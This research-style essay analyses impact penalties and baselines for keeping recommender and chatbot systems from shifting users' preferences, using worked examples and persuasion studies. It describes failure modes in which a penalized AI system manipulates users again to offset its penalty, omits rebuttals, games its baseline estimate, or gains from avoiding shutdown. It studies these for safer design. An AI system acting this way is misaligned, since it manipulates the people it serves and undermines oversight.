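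There are hints that such effects fade. In a separate test during the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot, which for some of them presented it favorably. The attitudes of those participants shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later 0.101 was left. In the main experiment, the effect was 0.099 among people whose conversations offered an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one within a week. The researchers chose to compare these groups after seeing the data, and people who talk about the economy just before a survey may differ from others. If influence does fade at this rate, people's views return at least part of the way after it stops, unlike those of the long-time algorithm users on X, which stayed where they were.

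### Opinions and preferences

Most of these experiments measured opinions, which can change without a change in preferences. A woman might want poor families to have enough to live on but oppose a basic income because she believes people would stop working. If a chatbot persuades her that they wouldn't, and she then supports it, her survey answer reverses even though she wants the same thing for poor families. A dynamic-reward model would count this as a change in her cognitive state, which includes beliefs, but a penalty meant to protect what people want probably shouldn't apply to it.

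Much of what persuasive AI does may be of this kind. Hackenburg and colleagues found evidence that the AI's advantage over human experts came from quickly deploying larger amounts of information. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had a language model discuss a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The model could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, depending on its instructions. Later corrections reversed the increase, as one would expect if the model had changed people's beliefs but not their values. This doesn't conflict with the result from X, where the algorithm merely stopped, because a correction gives people a new argument against the theory.

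What people identify with seems harder to change. On X, neither switch had a significant effect on party identification or on how warmly people felt toward the two parties, even where opinions about current events changed. Seven weeks may be too short to change these attachments. Moods can change quickly, but they aren't preferences either. In a Facebook experiment on 689,003 people, cited by Kanwal and Tran, changes to the feed shifted the emotions users expressed.

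Choices are better evidence of what people want, because people give something up to make them. Hackenburg and colleagues studied donations of real money, but a gift made in response to one conversation doesn't show that the donor will care more about the cause next month. The accounts people follow on X are closer to the tastes a recommender estimates, because people choose whom to follow and see the results every day.

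The clearest preference shift measured in these experiments is that people valued Facebook less after four weeks without it. They also used it much less after the experiment ended. Allcott and colleagues conclude that traditional measures may overstate how much Facebook is worth to its users. Part of the wish to use Facebook appears to come from using it. A penalty that took life without the platform as its baseline would therefore count users' attachment to the platform as a side effect. Seven-day retention, which Kuaishou treats as a measure of success, would partly measure the attachment that the penalty is meant to limit.

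## Would a penalized system undo its own influence on people?

With an inaction baseline, a system loses points in every week that a person differs from how they would have been without it. It can stop these losses by changing the person back. In the gridworlds of Krakovna and colleagues, an agent offset its own effect in this way by putting a vase it had saved back on the conveyor belt. The true-crime example shows how a system can similarly undo a change it made to a person's taste.

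Suppose a studio gives the platform a one-time bonus of 6 points if the user watches the first episode of a new series in week 1. The user will watch it only if the system pushes their taste by +1 that week. Nothing the user does afterwards earns any reward. In week 2, the system can leave the user alone or move their taste back with a push of −1.

| Taste | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
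| No influence | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Push, then rest | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Push, then pull back | 3.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

If the system pushes the user's taste up and then does nothing, the taste is 1 above the baseline in all four weeks, and the penalty is 4. If it pushes the taste up and then pulls it back, the penalty is 1. Both plans earn the bonus, so the system does better by manipulating the user a second time.

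The option of pulling back also makes the first push more attractive. With a penalty weight of 2, pushing and then resting scores 6 − 8 = −2 points, so a system that couldn't pull back would leave the user alone. Pushing and then pulling back scores 6 − 2 = 4 points. To prevent the push, the designer would need a weight above 6, whereas 1.5 would be enough if the system couldn't pull back.

With the stepwise inaction baseline, the system receives a penalty of 1 for the push. The user's taste in week 2 would then be 4 if the system did nothing more, so resting adds no penalty and pulling the taste back to 3 adds another 1. The total penalty is 1 for resting and 2 for pulling back, so the system no longer has an incentive to manipulate the user twice. However, the system would receive the same extra penalty if the first push had harmed the user and pulling back repaired the harm.

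The result with the inaction baseline depends on the system getting the bonus only once. If the system instead earns points equal to the user's taste every week, as in the original example, each week that the taste is 1 higher adds one point of engagement and one unit of penalty. If the penalty's weight is below 1, the system keeps the taste high, and if it is above 1, the system never pushes. Pushing and then pulling back is never the single best plan. Offsetting is therefore mainly a risk for systems that get their reward from one event, such as a purchase, a donation or a vote, and gain nothing from the person's tastes afterward.

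A limit on total influence, like the one Kanwal and Tran propose, doesn't remove the problem. A four-week push uses 4 points of the budget. With the same 4 points, a system could push and pull back four times over eight weeks and collect four bonuses. Their second limit, on the gap at any one time, wouldn't prevent this either if it allows the first push, because the gap never exceeds 1.

### Why a mind is harder to restore

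In the table, the user who was pushed and pulled back ends up with exactly the taste they would have had anyway. A real person would also remember the series and might have recommended it to a friend. If the designer penalizes only changes in the taste for true crime, the penalty falls to zero after the pull, but if it also covers memories, the person can never fully match the baseline again, so the system gains less by pulling back.

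*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* analyzes a simple model in which influence can be undone exactly. The model represents a user's taste and each item as directions. An item the user likes pulls the taste toward it, and the pull is stronger the more the user likes the item. If two items lie 45° to either side of the user's taste and the step size is 0.2, showing the first item turns the taste by about 5°, and showing the second turns it back to where it started. The paper proves more generally that if the catalog is varied enough, a system that knows a user's taste can choose items at random from a suitable mix and leave the taste almost unchanged, because the pushes cancel one another in the course of ordinary recommendation.

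This result applies to a mathematical model of a user with no memory. The paper also considers users who become less sensitive to recommendations over time. If the second item has half the strength of the first, the example user's taste ends up about 2.5° from where it began.

The system may manipulate a person more if their preferences are hard to change back. Suppose that, after the first push, a pull of −1 lowers the true-crime taste by only 0.5. One pull then leaves gaps of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, for a penalty of 2.5. A second pull in week 3 closes the gap and reduces the penalty to 1.5, which gives the system an incentive to manipulate the user three times instead of twice.

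To undo its influence, the system also has to know what the person's preferences would have been without it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* describes a similar difficulty with a room in which a visitor knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The right comparison is with what would have happened on this particular visit, and the paper says it is unclear how to make that comparison outside a simulation. A user's taste might naturally have reached 3 or 5 by week four, depending on whom they met. A system that knows only the average, 4, would return the user to the wrong taste in either case.

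### What happened when researchers reversed a belief

No published experiment, with real or simulated people, appears to test whether a penalized system undoes its own influence on preferences. The closest evidence from real people is about beliefs, and in that work the researchers decided in advance to reverse the influence.

In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, people chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model with its safeguards removed argued for it. Average belief rose by 13.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In a second conversation, participants learned that the model had misled them and read rebuttals of its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second experiment, which used an ordinary version of the model, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4. One participant's confidence that the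 government spreads chemtrails to control behavior rose from 49 to 99 and then fell to 10.

The correction left people more skeptical than they were originally, which was probably an improvement, since a fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. But a penalty on the distance from the original belief would be smallest if the correction stopped when people were as unsure as before, at around 55 on the scale. A system minimizing this penalty would have a reason to leave out some of the rebuttals.

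The first conversation also increased people's trust in AI and their belief in other conspiracy theories that it hadn't discussed. A system that reversed only the change in belief it was penalized for could leave these other effects in place.

The correction also told people what had happened, whereas a system that reverses a change in taste to reduce its penalty has no incentive to disclose it. Franklin and colleagues distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation. A penalty that depends only on the person's state can't make this distinction, because an honest correction and a second manipulation get the same penalty if they lead to the same state. The experiment also measured only beliefs right after the correction, not tastes, which may be harder to reverse. On X, for example, people kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm.

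### Changes that people want to keep

Returning a person to the baseline can be wrong even if it works perfectly. Suppose a tutoring program is rewarded when a student passes a geology exam, and its lessons have also made her like geology more than she otherwise would have. With an inaction baseline, the program is penalized for every week that her increased interest lasts, and it can reduce the penalty by making the remaining lessons dull. If the penalty also covers her knowledge, the program can reduce it by helping her forget what she learned.

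If the program had instead given the student the false idea that geologists can't find work, and she had lost interest as a result, she would want it to correct the idea and would be glad if her interest returned. An inaction baseline favors undoing both changes and a stepwise baseline discourages undoing either, regardless of what the student thinks of them.

Kanwal and Tran propose two other constraints that are relevant to these cases. The first, "reflective endorsement", depends on whether the person, judging by their final preferences, would rather things had gone differently. This could easily fail to protect the student, because if the program makes geology dull, she may no longer mind having lost interest. Kanwal and Tran mention that a designer could require endorsement over a period instead of at a single moment. That period could include the weeks when she still liked the subject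 and would have objected.

The second constraint, "epistemic integrity", requires that a system not be expected to increase the factual errors in beliefs that shape a person's preferences. It handles beliefs well in the two cases, allowing the program to correct the false idea about jobs and forbidding it to make her forget true facts about rocks. But it can't protect her liking for geology, because a liking isn't true or false. Kanwal and Tran haven't tested either constraint.

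### The debate over desirable offsetting

The question of when a system should undo its effects first came up for physical surroundings. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a post by Victoria Krakovna under her LessWrong username, gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to the store. The agent should close the door as it leaves, which is a form of offsetting. The stepwise baseline gives it no incentive to do so, because once the door is open, it would stay open by default.

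In a second example from the post, a car has to reach the end of a road. Once it has accelerated, doing nothing more would take it through a red light and into a pedestrian. A stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts penalizes the agent for this accident when it accelerates. Stopping at the light doesn't cancel that penalty and may add to it, since stopping now departs from the default. Vika concludes that the stepwise baseline involves a tradeoff, because the feature that prevents offsetting also removes any incentive to prevent harm that the agent has already set in motion.

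The same tradeoff appears in the true-crime example. With rollouts, pushing immediately adds a penalty of 4, which covers all four weeks of the higher taste. Pulling back in week 2 changes the remaining three weeks and adds another 3, so the total penalty is 7 if the system pulls back and 4 if it rests. With a weight of 2 and a bonus of 6, the system now leaves the user alone from the start, as the designer wanted. But if it does push, perhaps because the bonus is larger, it has a strong reason not to undo the effect.

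In a comment on the post, the researcher Stuart Armstrong called the stepwise penalty time-inconsistent. This can mean, as in the example, that a taste of 3 in week 2 is exactly on course before the push but counts as a deviation of 1 after it.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* suggests that an agent should undo effects that were only a means to the task, like the open door, but not effects that were part of the task's purpose, like the vase being safe. The paper proposes using the inaction baseline, which allows all offsetting, and designing the task reward to protect the purpose. An agent that earns a point at every step at which the vase is intact earns more by keeping it off the belt. Similarly, a tutoring program that earned points for every week the student remembered her geology would earn fewer if it made her forget it.

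Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this proposal, and each applies to people as well:

- **The continuing reward can cause harm itself.** A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent pursue the rewarded state and ignore its side effects. For a recommender, a reward for every week the user still likes true crime is close to ordinary engagement, which is what creates the incentive to change tastes in the first place.
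- **Many tasks have no point at which they are complete.** A chatbot that keeps someone company earns its reward bit by bit, so there is no finished state for a designer to reward.
- **The agent gains from staying switched on.** It keeps earning after the task is done, so it has an incentive to prevent a shutdown. A tutoring program with this kind of reward could gain by discouraging the student from leaving.

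For tasks with only occasional rewards, Vika alternatively suggests restarting the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a reward. In the true-crime example, the baseline would restart from 3.5 after the bonus and then rise to 4, 4.5 and 5. Resting would add no further penalty, and pulling back would add a penalty of 3. This prevents the second manipulation, but does so by treating the user's manipulated taste as the new normal.

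Lindner and colleagues suggest two other directions. One is to simulate the future with the agent's own plan instead of assuming that it does nothing after its next action. If the agent plans to pull back, the penalty for the push is then only 1, because the simulation includes the pull. The penalty for the pull is still 3, so the total is 4, the same as for pushing and resting. Repairing the effect no longer increases the total penalty, but it doesn't reduce it either.

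The other approach uses a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which. The agent would have to leave alone anything caused by reaching its goal, but could undo everything else. This would protect the vase, which is safe because the agent took it off the belt, and still let the agent close the door. But it could go wrong for the geology student. Her liking for the subject made her study, which helped her pass, so the liking is a cause of reaching the goal, not a result of it. The rule would therefore let the program undo it, like the open door. Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is still unsolved even for physical tasks. It is harder with people, because whether a change should stay also depends on what the person thinks of it, not only on its role in the task.

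### When the penalty scores what people choose

The 2022 recommender objective of Carroll and colleagues compares users partly with their natural preferences, but it scores the items users pick rather than their tastes. This changes the incentive for offsetting that one might expect from the comparison.

In the version of the true-crime example where the user watches one true-crime video a week whatever the system does, engagement over four weeks is 17 if the system pushes and rests, and 14 if it pulls back. Pulling back reduces the distances from initial and natural preferences by 3 each. With a weight of 1/3 on each distance, pulling back would lower the penalty by 2 points but engagement by 3, so the system leaves the user's taste where it is.

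If the user's choices can change, the system has two ways to raise its score. Suppose that, in the circular simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender has moved a user's taste from 130° to 270°, but the taste would naturally be at 80° by now. The recommender can show the user only items near 120°, or it can also move the user's taste to 80°.

| User's taste | Item picked | Current | Initial | Natural | Sum |
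|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270° | 270° | 1.00 | −0.77 | −0.98 | −0.75 |
| 270° | 120° | −0.87 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 80° | 120° | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 2.52 |

Limiting the slate raises the sum from −0.75 to 0.88 without changing the user's taste. The user dislikes the item but, in this simulation, has to pick something. Moving the taste back as well raises the sum to 2.52. Only the Current score changes, and it rises because the user now likes what the recommender offers. So the sum rewards restoring the taste only insofar as this changes what the user picks or how much they enjoy it. It would also reward moving the user to 120°, where they would like the item even more, although that was neither their initial nor their natural taste.

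In the experiment, the recommender could not limit choices this tightly because each of its six slates covered a wide range of items, with a standard deviation of 60°. Under Carroll and colleagues' choice rule, a user at 270° who saw a slate centered on 120° would still most often pick items at around 240°. The recommender therefore had more incentive to change users' tastes than it would with narrower slates. Real users could also leave an app that offered only things they disliked, which would limit this strategy. The experiment had no one-time bonus, and Carroll and colleagues did not check whether any recommender moved users' tastes away and then back.

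A recommender might also reduce the penalty by changing the estimate of the baseline. In the general version of the training procedure, the program re-estimates the user's starting preferences at every step, using the choices the user has made so far with the recommender in training. It then simulates natural preferences from the new estimate. If the estimator doesn't fully account for the recommender's influence on those choices, it could mistake a user whom the recommender had pushed toward 270° for one who had always been closer to it. The estimated natural preferences would then move toward the user's changed taste, and the penalty would shrink even though the recommender hadn't undone any of its influence.

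## Does a step-by-step comparison catch slow influence?

The stepwise inaction baseline counts only the latest action, so a system that has changed someone's preferences gains nothing by changing them back. For the same reason, the comparison leaves out earlier influence. The table shows how this affects the full push in the true-crime example.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
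| Taste with the full push | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 8 | |
| Taste if the system had never acted | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | |
| Penalty with the inaction baseline | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Taste if the system had skipped only that week's push | 2.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 7 | |
| Penalty with the stepwise baseline | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

In week 2 the user's taste is 5. Without that week's push it would be 4, which is the baseline, so the stepwise penalty is 1. The push from week 1 raises both numbers equally, so it adds nothing to the penalty. The baseline rises with the user's taste, and by week 4 it is 7, although the taste would be only 4 if the system had never acted.

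A designer might still prefer the stepwise baseline because it requires much less prediction. In the 2022 recommender paper by Carroll and colleagues, the least accurate estimates were of users as they would have been with a different history. The stepwise baseline starts with users as they are now and requires predicting only one step ahead. Vika considers it an advantage that this baseline depends only on the previous state, not the path that led there. A platform could test the predictions by withholding its recommendations from randomly chosen users for a week.

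Such a test might find no effect on people who have used a system for years, as happened when Gauthier and colleagues switched off X's algorithm for existing users. The penalty would then be close to zero, even if the system had already changed those people a great deal.

### When the steps add up

In the true-crime example, the stepwise total still limits how far the user can end up from their natural taste. The taste drifts by 0.5 a week whatever its level, and the penalty is the plain distance between two tastes. Under these two conditions,

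final gap ≤ sum of the stepwise penalties

Four pushes of +1 add up to a penalty of 4 and leave the user 4 away from their natural taste. Three pushes of +1 and one of -1 add up to the same penalty but leave a gap of only 2. Smaller pushes don't reduce the total penalty for the same overall change, since sixteen pushes of +0.25 also add up to 4. If a designer caps the total penalty at 4, the user can never end up more than 4 away from their natural taste.

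However, the total leaves out how long a change lasts. A push in week 1 and a push in week 4 each add 1 to the total, but the early one raises engagement for four weeks and the late one for only one. With a penalty weight of 2.5, the system pushes in week 1, when a push earns 4 points, and in week 2, when it earns 3, and then stops.

To prevent every push, the designer needs a weight above 4. If the system runs for a year, the weight has to exceed 52, because a push in the first week increases the system's reward 52 times and is penalized only once. With the inaction baseline, any weight above 1 is enough, however long the system runs.

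Inaction rollouts, the simulated futures in which the system stops acting, solve this problem. If the rollouts extend to the end of the four weeks, the penalties for the pushes are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The total is 10, the same as with the inaction baseline, so a weight above 1 is again enough.

### Smaller steps under a squared distance

A designer may square the distance to penalize large changes disproportionately more than small ones. With the stepwise baseline, this reduces the penalty for slow influence. A shift of 4 incurs a total penalty of 16 if the system makes it all at once, 4 if it takes four equal steps and 1 if it takes sixteen. In general, the total penalty for a shift of D in n equal steps is D²/n, which approaches zero as the steps get smaller.

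If the penalty adds up the squared change at each step, it also depends on what the designer counts as a step. Suppose a platform makes 100 recommendations a week, and each moves the user's taste by 0.01 in the same direction. Over four weeks the taste moves by 4. If a step is a week, the penalty is 4 (4 × 1²). If a step is a single recommendation, the penalty is 0.04 (400 × 0.01²), although the user has seen the same videos.

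Ignoring small changes altogether is even worse. A designer might reasonably do this because measured preferences are noisy, as in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues. But if the penalty applies only to changes of 0.3 or more, sixteen steps of 0.25 incur no penalty.

Rollouts don't solve this problem, because they still measure the effect of one action at a time. With a squared distance, the total penalty for the four weekly pushes is 10 with rollouts and 30 with the inaction baseline. Under the inaction baseline, the last week alone adds 16, because the user is then 4 away from their natural taste, however gradually they got there.

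### Changes that grow after the push

So far, a push of 1 has left a permanent gap of 1. Suppose instead that any gap between the user's taste and their natural taste grows by half each week. A single push of 1 in the first week then leaves gaps of 1, 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375. The plain stepwise penalty is 1 in the first week and 0 after that, because the later growth happens whether or not the system acts. With rollouts over the same four weeks, the penalty is 1 + 1.5 + 2.25 + 3.375 = 8.125.

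The next table shows what happens if the system gives the full push in all four weeks.

| Each week, an existing gap | Gap in week 4 | Plain stepwise penalty | Inaction penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by half | 1.875 | 4 | 6.125 |
| Stays the same | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Grows by half | 8.125 | 4 | 16.375 |

The plain stepwise penalty is 4 in every row. If gaps shrink, it overstates how far the user ends up from their natural taste, which is safe. If gaps grow, it understates that distance, and the guarantee from the previous example fails. Rollouts through week 4 give the same totals as the inaction baseline in all three rows.

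A gap can grow because people act on their new tastes. A user who has come to like true crime might subscribe to a podcast, join a forum and send episodes to a friend, who sends others back. Within a few weeks, much of the content that strengthens the taste comes from the user's own choices. On X, people kept following the accounts that the algorithm had led them to. Kanwal and Tran also point to research on sunk costs, which finds that people tend to persist with something they have invested in even when stopping would be better. Once made, these choices become part of what the stepwise baseline counts as normal. A more general objection to impact measures is that a system's effects can also pass through other agents, whose behavior the baseline may treat as given.

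The model in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* contains a loop of this kind, because items the user likes attract their taste and items they dislike push it away. A version of the user at 85° from an item mildly likes it, while a version at 95° mildly dislikes it. If both see the item repeatedly with a step size of 0.2, the gap between them grows from 10° to 57° after ten viewings and 147° after twenty. If a system caused the original 10° shift and the user would keep seeing the item anyway, perhaps through friends, the plain stepwise penalty would count only the 10°.

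The loop is an assumption of the model, and other assumptions give the opposite result. The same paper notes that people tire of items that are too similar, which works against the loop. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) simulates hedonic adaptation, the tendency of people's feelings to return to their usual level. With adaptation alone, preferences returned to a fixed point whatever the recommender did. When simulated users also came to like things more after seeing them, adaptation still reduced how far their preferences moved.

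### Does influence on real people grow or fade?

Most of the influence from a single conversation fades. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after an AI had argued with them about UK policy. Among the 2,782 people who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. The AI had also succeeded in raising money for Save the Children, but about four and a half months later the researchers could detect no effect on a new decision about donating. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month.

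A small experiment on moral judgments found no such decline. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then tried to change some of their ratings. When it argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44 right after the conversation and was 4.67 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81.

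Teng and colleagues write that the effects strengthened over time, but their tests found no significant difference between ratings right after the conversation and ratings two weeks later. Only 47 people came back, and only 26 people had any ratings low enough for the chatbot to argue for a stricter view. This is decent evidence that the shifts lasted two weeks, but weak evidence that they grew.

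Repeated influence might have a different effect than a single conversation, but Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that the effect of covert persuasion increased over their eight-week study.

These studies mostly concern opinions and judgments, and none of them changed people's surroundings to fit their new views. A recommender does this routinely. If a user follows a new account, its posts appear in the feed the next day. The plain stepwise penalty therefore probably overstates the lasting change from one-off persuasion. It is more likely to understate the change on a platform where people's choices determine what they see next, although the experiment on X shows only that such choices persist, not that a gap grows week by week.

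### How far ahead should the rollouts look?

Longer rollouts catch more delayed influence, but they can make the penalty too large for almost any action. Suppose again that gaps grow by half each week. A push of 0.01 gets a penalty of 0.08 if the rollout covers four weeks and 2.57 if it covers twelve. Gaps in real tastes can't grow like this forever, but a system that expected such growth for even a few months would have a strong reason to recommend nothing.

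Lindner and colleagues describe the same problem for physical surroundings and add that it gets worse as an agent becomes better at predicting the consequences of its actions. A recommender that could predict a user's life in detail might foresee that a ten-minute video will make the user miss a neighbor who would have talked them into gardening. The penalty would then include the interest in gardening that the user never developed, even though the video's content had nothing to do with gardening.

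One remedy is to describe the person more coarsely, for instance by their taste for whole genres instead of particular shows. Lindner and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because small disturbances can have large effects that show even in a coarse description. They also discuss comparing probabilities instead of two specific futures. Watching the video is about as likely to cause a lucky meeting as to prevent one, so averaging over chance events cancels the effect on gardening. Any reliable effect of the video on its viewers would remain. In 2021, they knew of no impact measure that compared probabilities in this way.

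Rollouts also assume that the system stops after each action. Lindner and colleagues compare this to an agent that can jump but can't plan its landing. Suppose a language course begins with a hard lesson that frustrates beginners, and the next few lessons restore their interest. The rollout for the first lesson assumes the course ends there, so the penalty treats the frustration as permanent.

### A limit on the gap itself

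The "bounded influence" constraint that Kanwal and Tran propose avoids some of these problems by never moving the baseline. In symbols, its two limits on the gap from that baseline are

Σₜ gap(t) ≤ B and gap(t) ≤ δₘₐₓ at every step t

B is a budget for the whole period, and δₘₐₓ limits the gap at any one time. Both limits catch slow influence. A system that pushes preferences by 0.1 a week reaches a limit of 3 after 30 weeks, or sooner if gaps grow by themselves.

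Kanwal and Tran introduce δₘₐₓ to limit the speed of change and call it "the maximum permitted single-step shift". But the formula compares the person with the baseline at time t, not with the same person one step earlier, so it limits distance from the baseline. Suppose δₘₐₓ is 3 and a user's taste is 3 above the baseline. A system that moved it to 3 below the baseline within a week would satisfy the condition, although the taste had moved by 6. A system that started with a taste at the baseline and gradually pushed it away, by 0.1 a week, would violate the condition after the thirtieth week.

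To limit speed, the formula would have to track how much the gap changes from one step to the next:

speed(t) = |(tasteₜ − baselineₜ) − (tasteₜ₋₁ − baselineₜ₋₁)|

In the original true-crime example, both this and the plain stepwise penalty equal the size of that week's push. A designer could therefore reasonably use the stepwise comparison to catch sudden influence, alongside the limit on the gap. As written, the constraint limits speed only loosely, since a taste that has to stay within 3 of the baseline can still move by as much as 6 relative to it in one step.

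The budget causes another problem for systems that run for years. A lasting gap of 0.5 uses up a budget of 10 in 20 weeks, even if the system does nothing more and the user is happy with the change. A designer could renew the budget every four weeks, but if the baseline also restarts from the user's current taste each time, slow influence becomes possible again. A push of 0.5 every week stays within a budget of 5 in each four-week period, because the gaps of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 add up to 5. After a year, the taste is 26 above where it would have been without the system. Renewing the budget while keeping the original baseline would prevent this, but it would require predicting the user's taste without the system over an ever longer period.

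Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline after each reward, though she intends this only for tasks with rare rewards. The suggestion has a similar weakness here, because a recommender rewarded for engagement every week would restart its baseline every week, making it a stepwise baseline.

Because the constraint compares averages, it can also miss influence when the outcome is uncertain. If a series is equally likely to raise or lower a user's taste by 4, the average doesn't change and the gap is 0, even though the user's taste is certain to change by 4.

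### Can a system disagree with its later self?

In July 2020, Stuart Armstrong called the stepwise penalty time-inconsistent, meaning that an agent would give up some reward now to restrict its own later choices.

In Armstrong's example, a robot on a grid earns a reward for reaching a blue button. The attainable utility penalty has only one extra goal, pressing a red button, so the robot loses points whenever a move changes how soon it could press that button. A short route of 8 steps passes close to the red button, while a route of 46 steps stays farther away and brings a smaller penalty.

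Now suppose the robot must move south to press the red button, and it can block itself from moving south for a number of turns. During the block, its best plan for pressing the button would be to walk to the square just above the button and wait. How soon it could press the button therefore depends on when the block ends and no longer on where the robot stands. The robot takes one penalty for blocking itself and then walks the short route without further penalty. It was never going to press the red button, so it gives up only moves it would not have made.

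Armstrong's argument applies to the starting-state and inaction baselines as well as the stepwise one, because in each case the penalty depends on what the robot could do from its current state. In a follow-up, he attributed the problem to this feature of attainable utility rather than to the moving baseline. By contrast, a penalty that depends only on the current and previous states works like an ordinary reward, which gives an agent no reason to restrict itself. Armstrong notes that this distinction is partly a matter of description, since a designer can also represent a blocked move as a feature of the state.

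A penalty on the distance between two tastes therefore avoids the problem whichever of the three baselines it uses, as long as its formula doesn't refer to what the system could do. In the true-crime example, the plain stepwise penalty is lower for resting after a push than for pulling back, so a system planning ahead in week 1 chooses to rest in week 2 and makes the same choice when week 2 comes.

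Penalizing changes in attainable utility could bring the problem back. Suppose a recommender loses points whenever it changes how much gardening content it could get the user to watch. It might do best to lock itself out of recommending gardening for a month, take one penalty, and then push true crime without further penalties. It was never going to recommend gardening, but the user loses the gardening videos.

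A related problem can arise if rollouts follow the system's own plan, as Lindner and colleagues suggest. In the example with the studio's one-time bonus, a system that plans to pull the user's taste back receives a penalty of only 1 for the push. By week 2, only pulling back would add to the penalty, so the system does better by dropping the plan. The user's taste then stays changed for all four weeks, although the system was penalized for only one week of change.

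## How should the difference between two sets of preferences be measured?

In the true-crime example, the user has only one taste, so the gap from the baseline can be found by subtraction. Real users have tastes for many things, so a designer has to choose a formula that reduces all the changes to one number. Which changes count as large depends on the formula.

Suppose a user has tastes for true crime and gardening only. The table measures four changes in three ways:

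- **Straight-line distance** treats the two tastes as coordinates on a map.
- **Change in picks** is how far the share of true-crime picks moves when a slate holds equal amounts of both genres. It uses the choice rule of Carroll and colleagues with β = 1.
- **Correlation distance** is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the old and new tastes. It runs from 0 to 1, and with only two genres it must be one or the other.

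| Tastes (true crime, gardening) | Straight-line distance | Change in picks | Correlation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) becomes (0, 0.1) | 0.14 | 5 points | 1 |
| (1, 0) becomes (−1, 0) | 2 | 46 points | 1 |
| (4, 0) becomes (8, 0) | 4 | 2 points | 0 |
| (1, 0) becomes (4, 3) | 4.2 | 0 points | 0 |

### Distances between tastes

Kanwal and Tran suggest using the straight-line distance or the sum of the absolute differences when a list of numbers represents the preferences. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC* that two AI reward functions compared this way can be far apart and still rank every policy identically, or be very close and rank them in opposite orders. The same happens with tastes. In the first row of the table, the user's favorite genre changes but the distance is tiny, while in the third row the favorite stays the same and the distance is 4.

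*STARC* puts reward functions on a common scale before comparing them. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) uses the correlation distance, which also ignores scale. Ignoring scale makes sense for an AI system, because doubling all its rewards doesn't change which policy is best. But it is a poor fit for a person, because someone whose taste for true crime rises from 4 to 8 might go from enjoying it to watching it all night.

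The straight-line distance does reflect that change, but its size depends on how the designer divides up the content. If true crime is one genre and the user's taste for it rises by 1, the distance is 1. If the designer splits it into four subgenres and the taste for each rises by 1, the distance is 2, and the sum of absolute differences is 4.

### Distances between choices

A designer can instead compare what people would pick. Kanwal and Tran recommend this when nobody can observe the preferences directly, as long as the set of options stays the same each time. This lets a platform check predicted picks against real ones. Carroll and colleagues note that measuring behavior alone would also remove the need to assume a choice rule, but it would no longer capture the hidden preferences behind the behavior.

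The result depends heavily on which options are on the slate. In the third row of the table, the user already picked true crime 98% of the time, so doubling the taste for it could hardly raise that share. If the slate had paired true crime with a genre worth 4 to the user, the same shift would have raised the share from 50% to 98%. A slate without true crime would have shown no change.

Kanwal and Tran name two formulas for comparing the predicted picks. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how little two sets of probabilities overlap, from 0 for identical sets to 1 for no overlap. It doesn't take into account how similar the items are. If a user switches entirely from true-crime documentaries to true-crime podcasts, the divergence is 1, the same as for a switch to gardening. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the probability has to move to turn one set into the other. If the designer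 puts podcasts 0.1 away from documentaries and gardening 1 away, the two switches count as 0.1 and 1. These values are more sensible, but the designer has to supply every distance.

### Engagement judged by other preferences

The 2022 recommender penalty uses a third measure, a distance D. It is the value of the items a user picks under their current tastes, minus the value of those same items under the "safe" tastes. D is convenient because it has the same units as engagement. Carroll and colleagues write that other distances could easily replace it, and there are good reasons to replace it.

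Skalse and colleagues list the conditions that a distance between reward functions should meet. It should be zero between a reward function and itself, never negative, and the same in both directions, and the distance from one function to another should never exceed the total distance by way of a third. D meets the first condition but can be negative. In the experiment with true users, the distance from initial preferences was 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93 for the penalized long-horizon recommender and 7.49 + 0.08 = 7.57 for the unpenalized one. Adding the distances from natural preferences (0.71 and 8.58) and weighting each by 1/3 gives the unpenalized recommender a penalty of 5.38 and the penalized one a bonus of 0.07.

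A bonus can reward the system for harming the user. Suppose the user in the true-crime example watches one true-crime video a week whatever happens, and the system pushes the taste down by 1 every week. The taste falls to 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, so the four videos are worth 3 in total. They would be worth 8 by the initial tastes and 13 by the natural ones, so the two distances are −5 and −10, and the system collects a bonus of 5.

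This doesn't benefit the system under the 2022 objective, because engagement falls by 10. But a platform that earns a flat fee per video would lose no money, and its system would gain by making users dislike what they watch. D is therefore much less safe as a general measure than as part of the 2022 objective.

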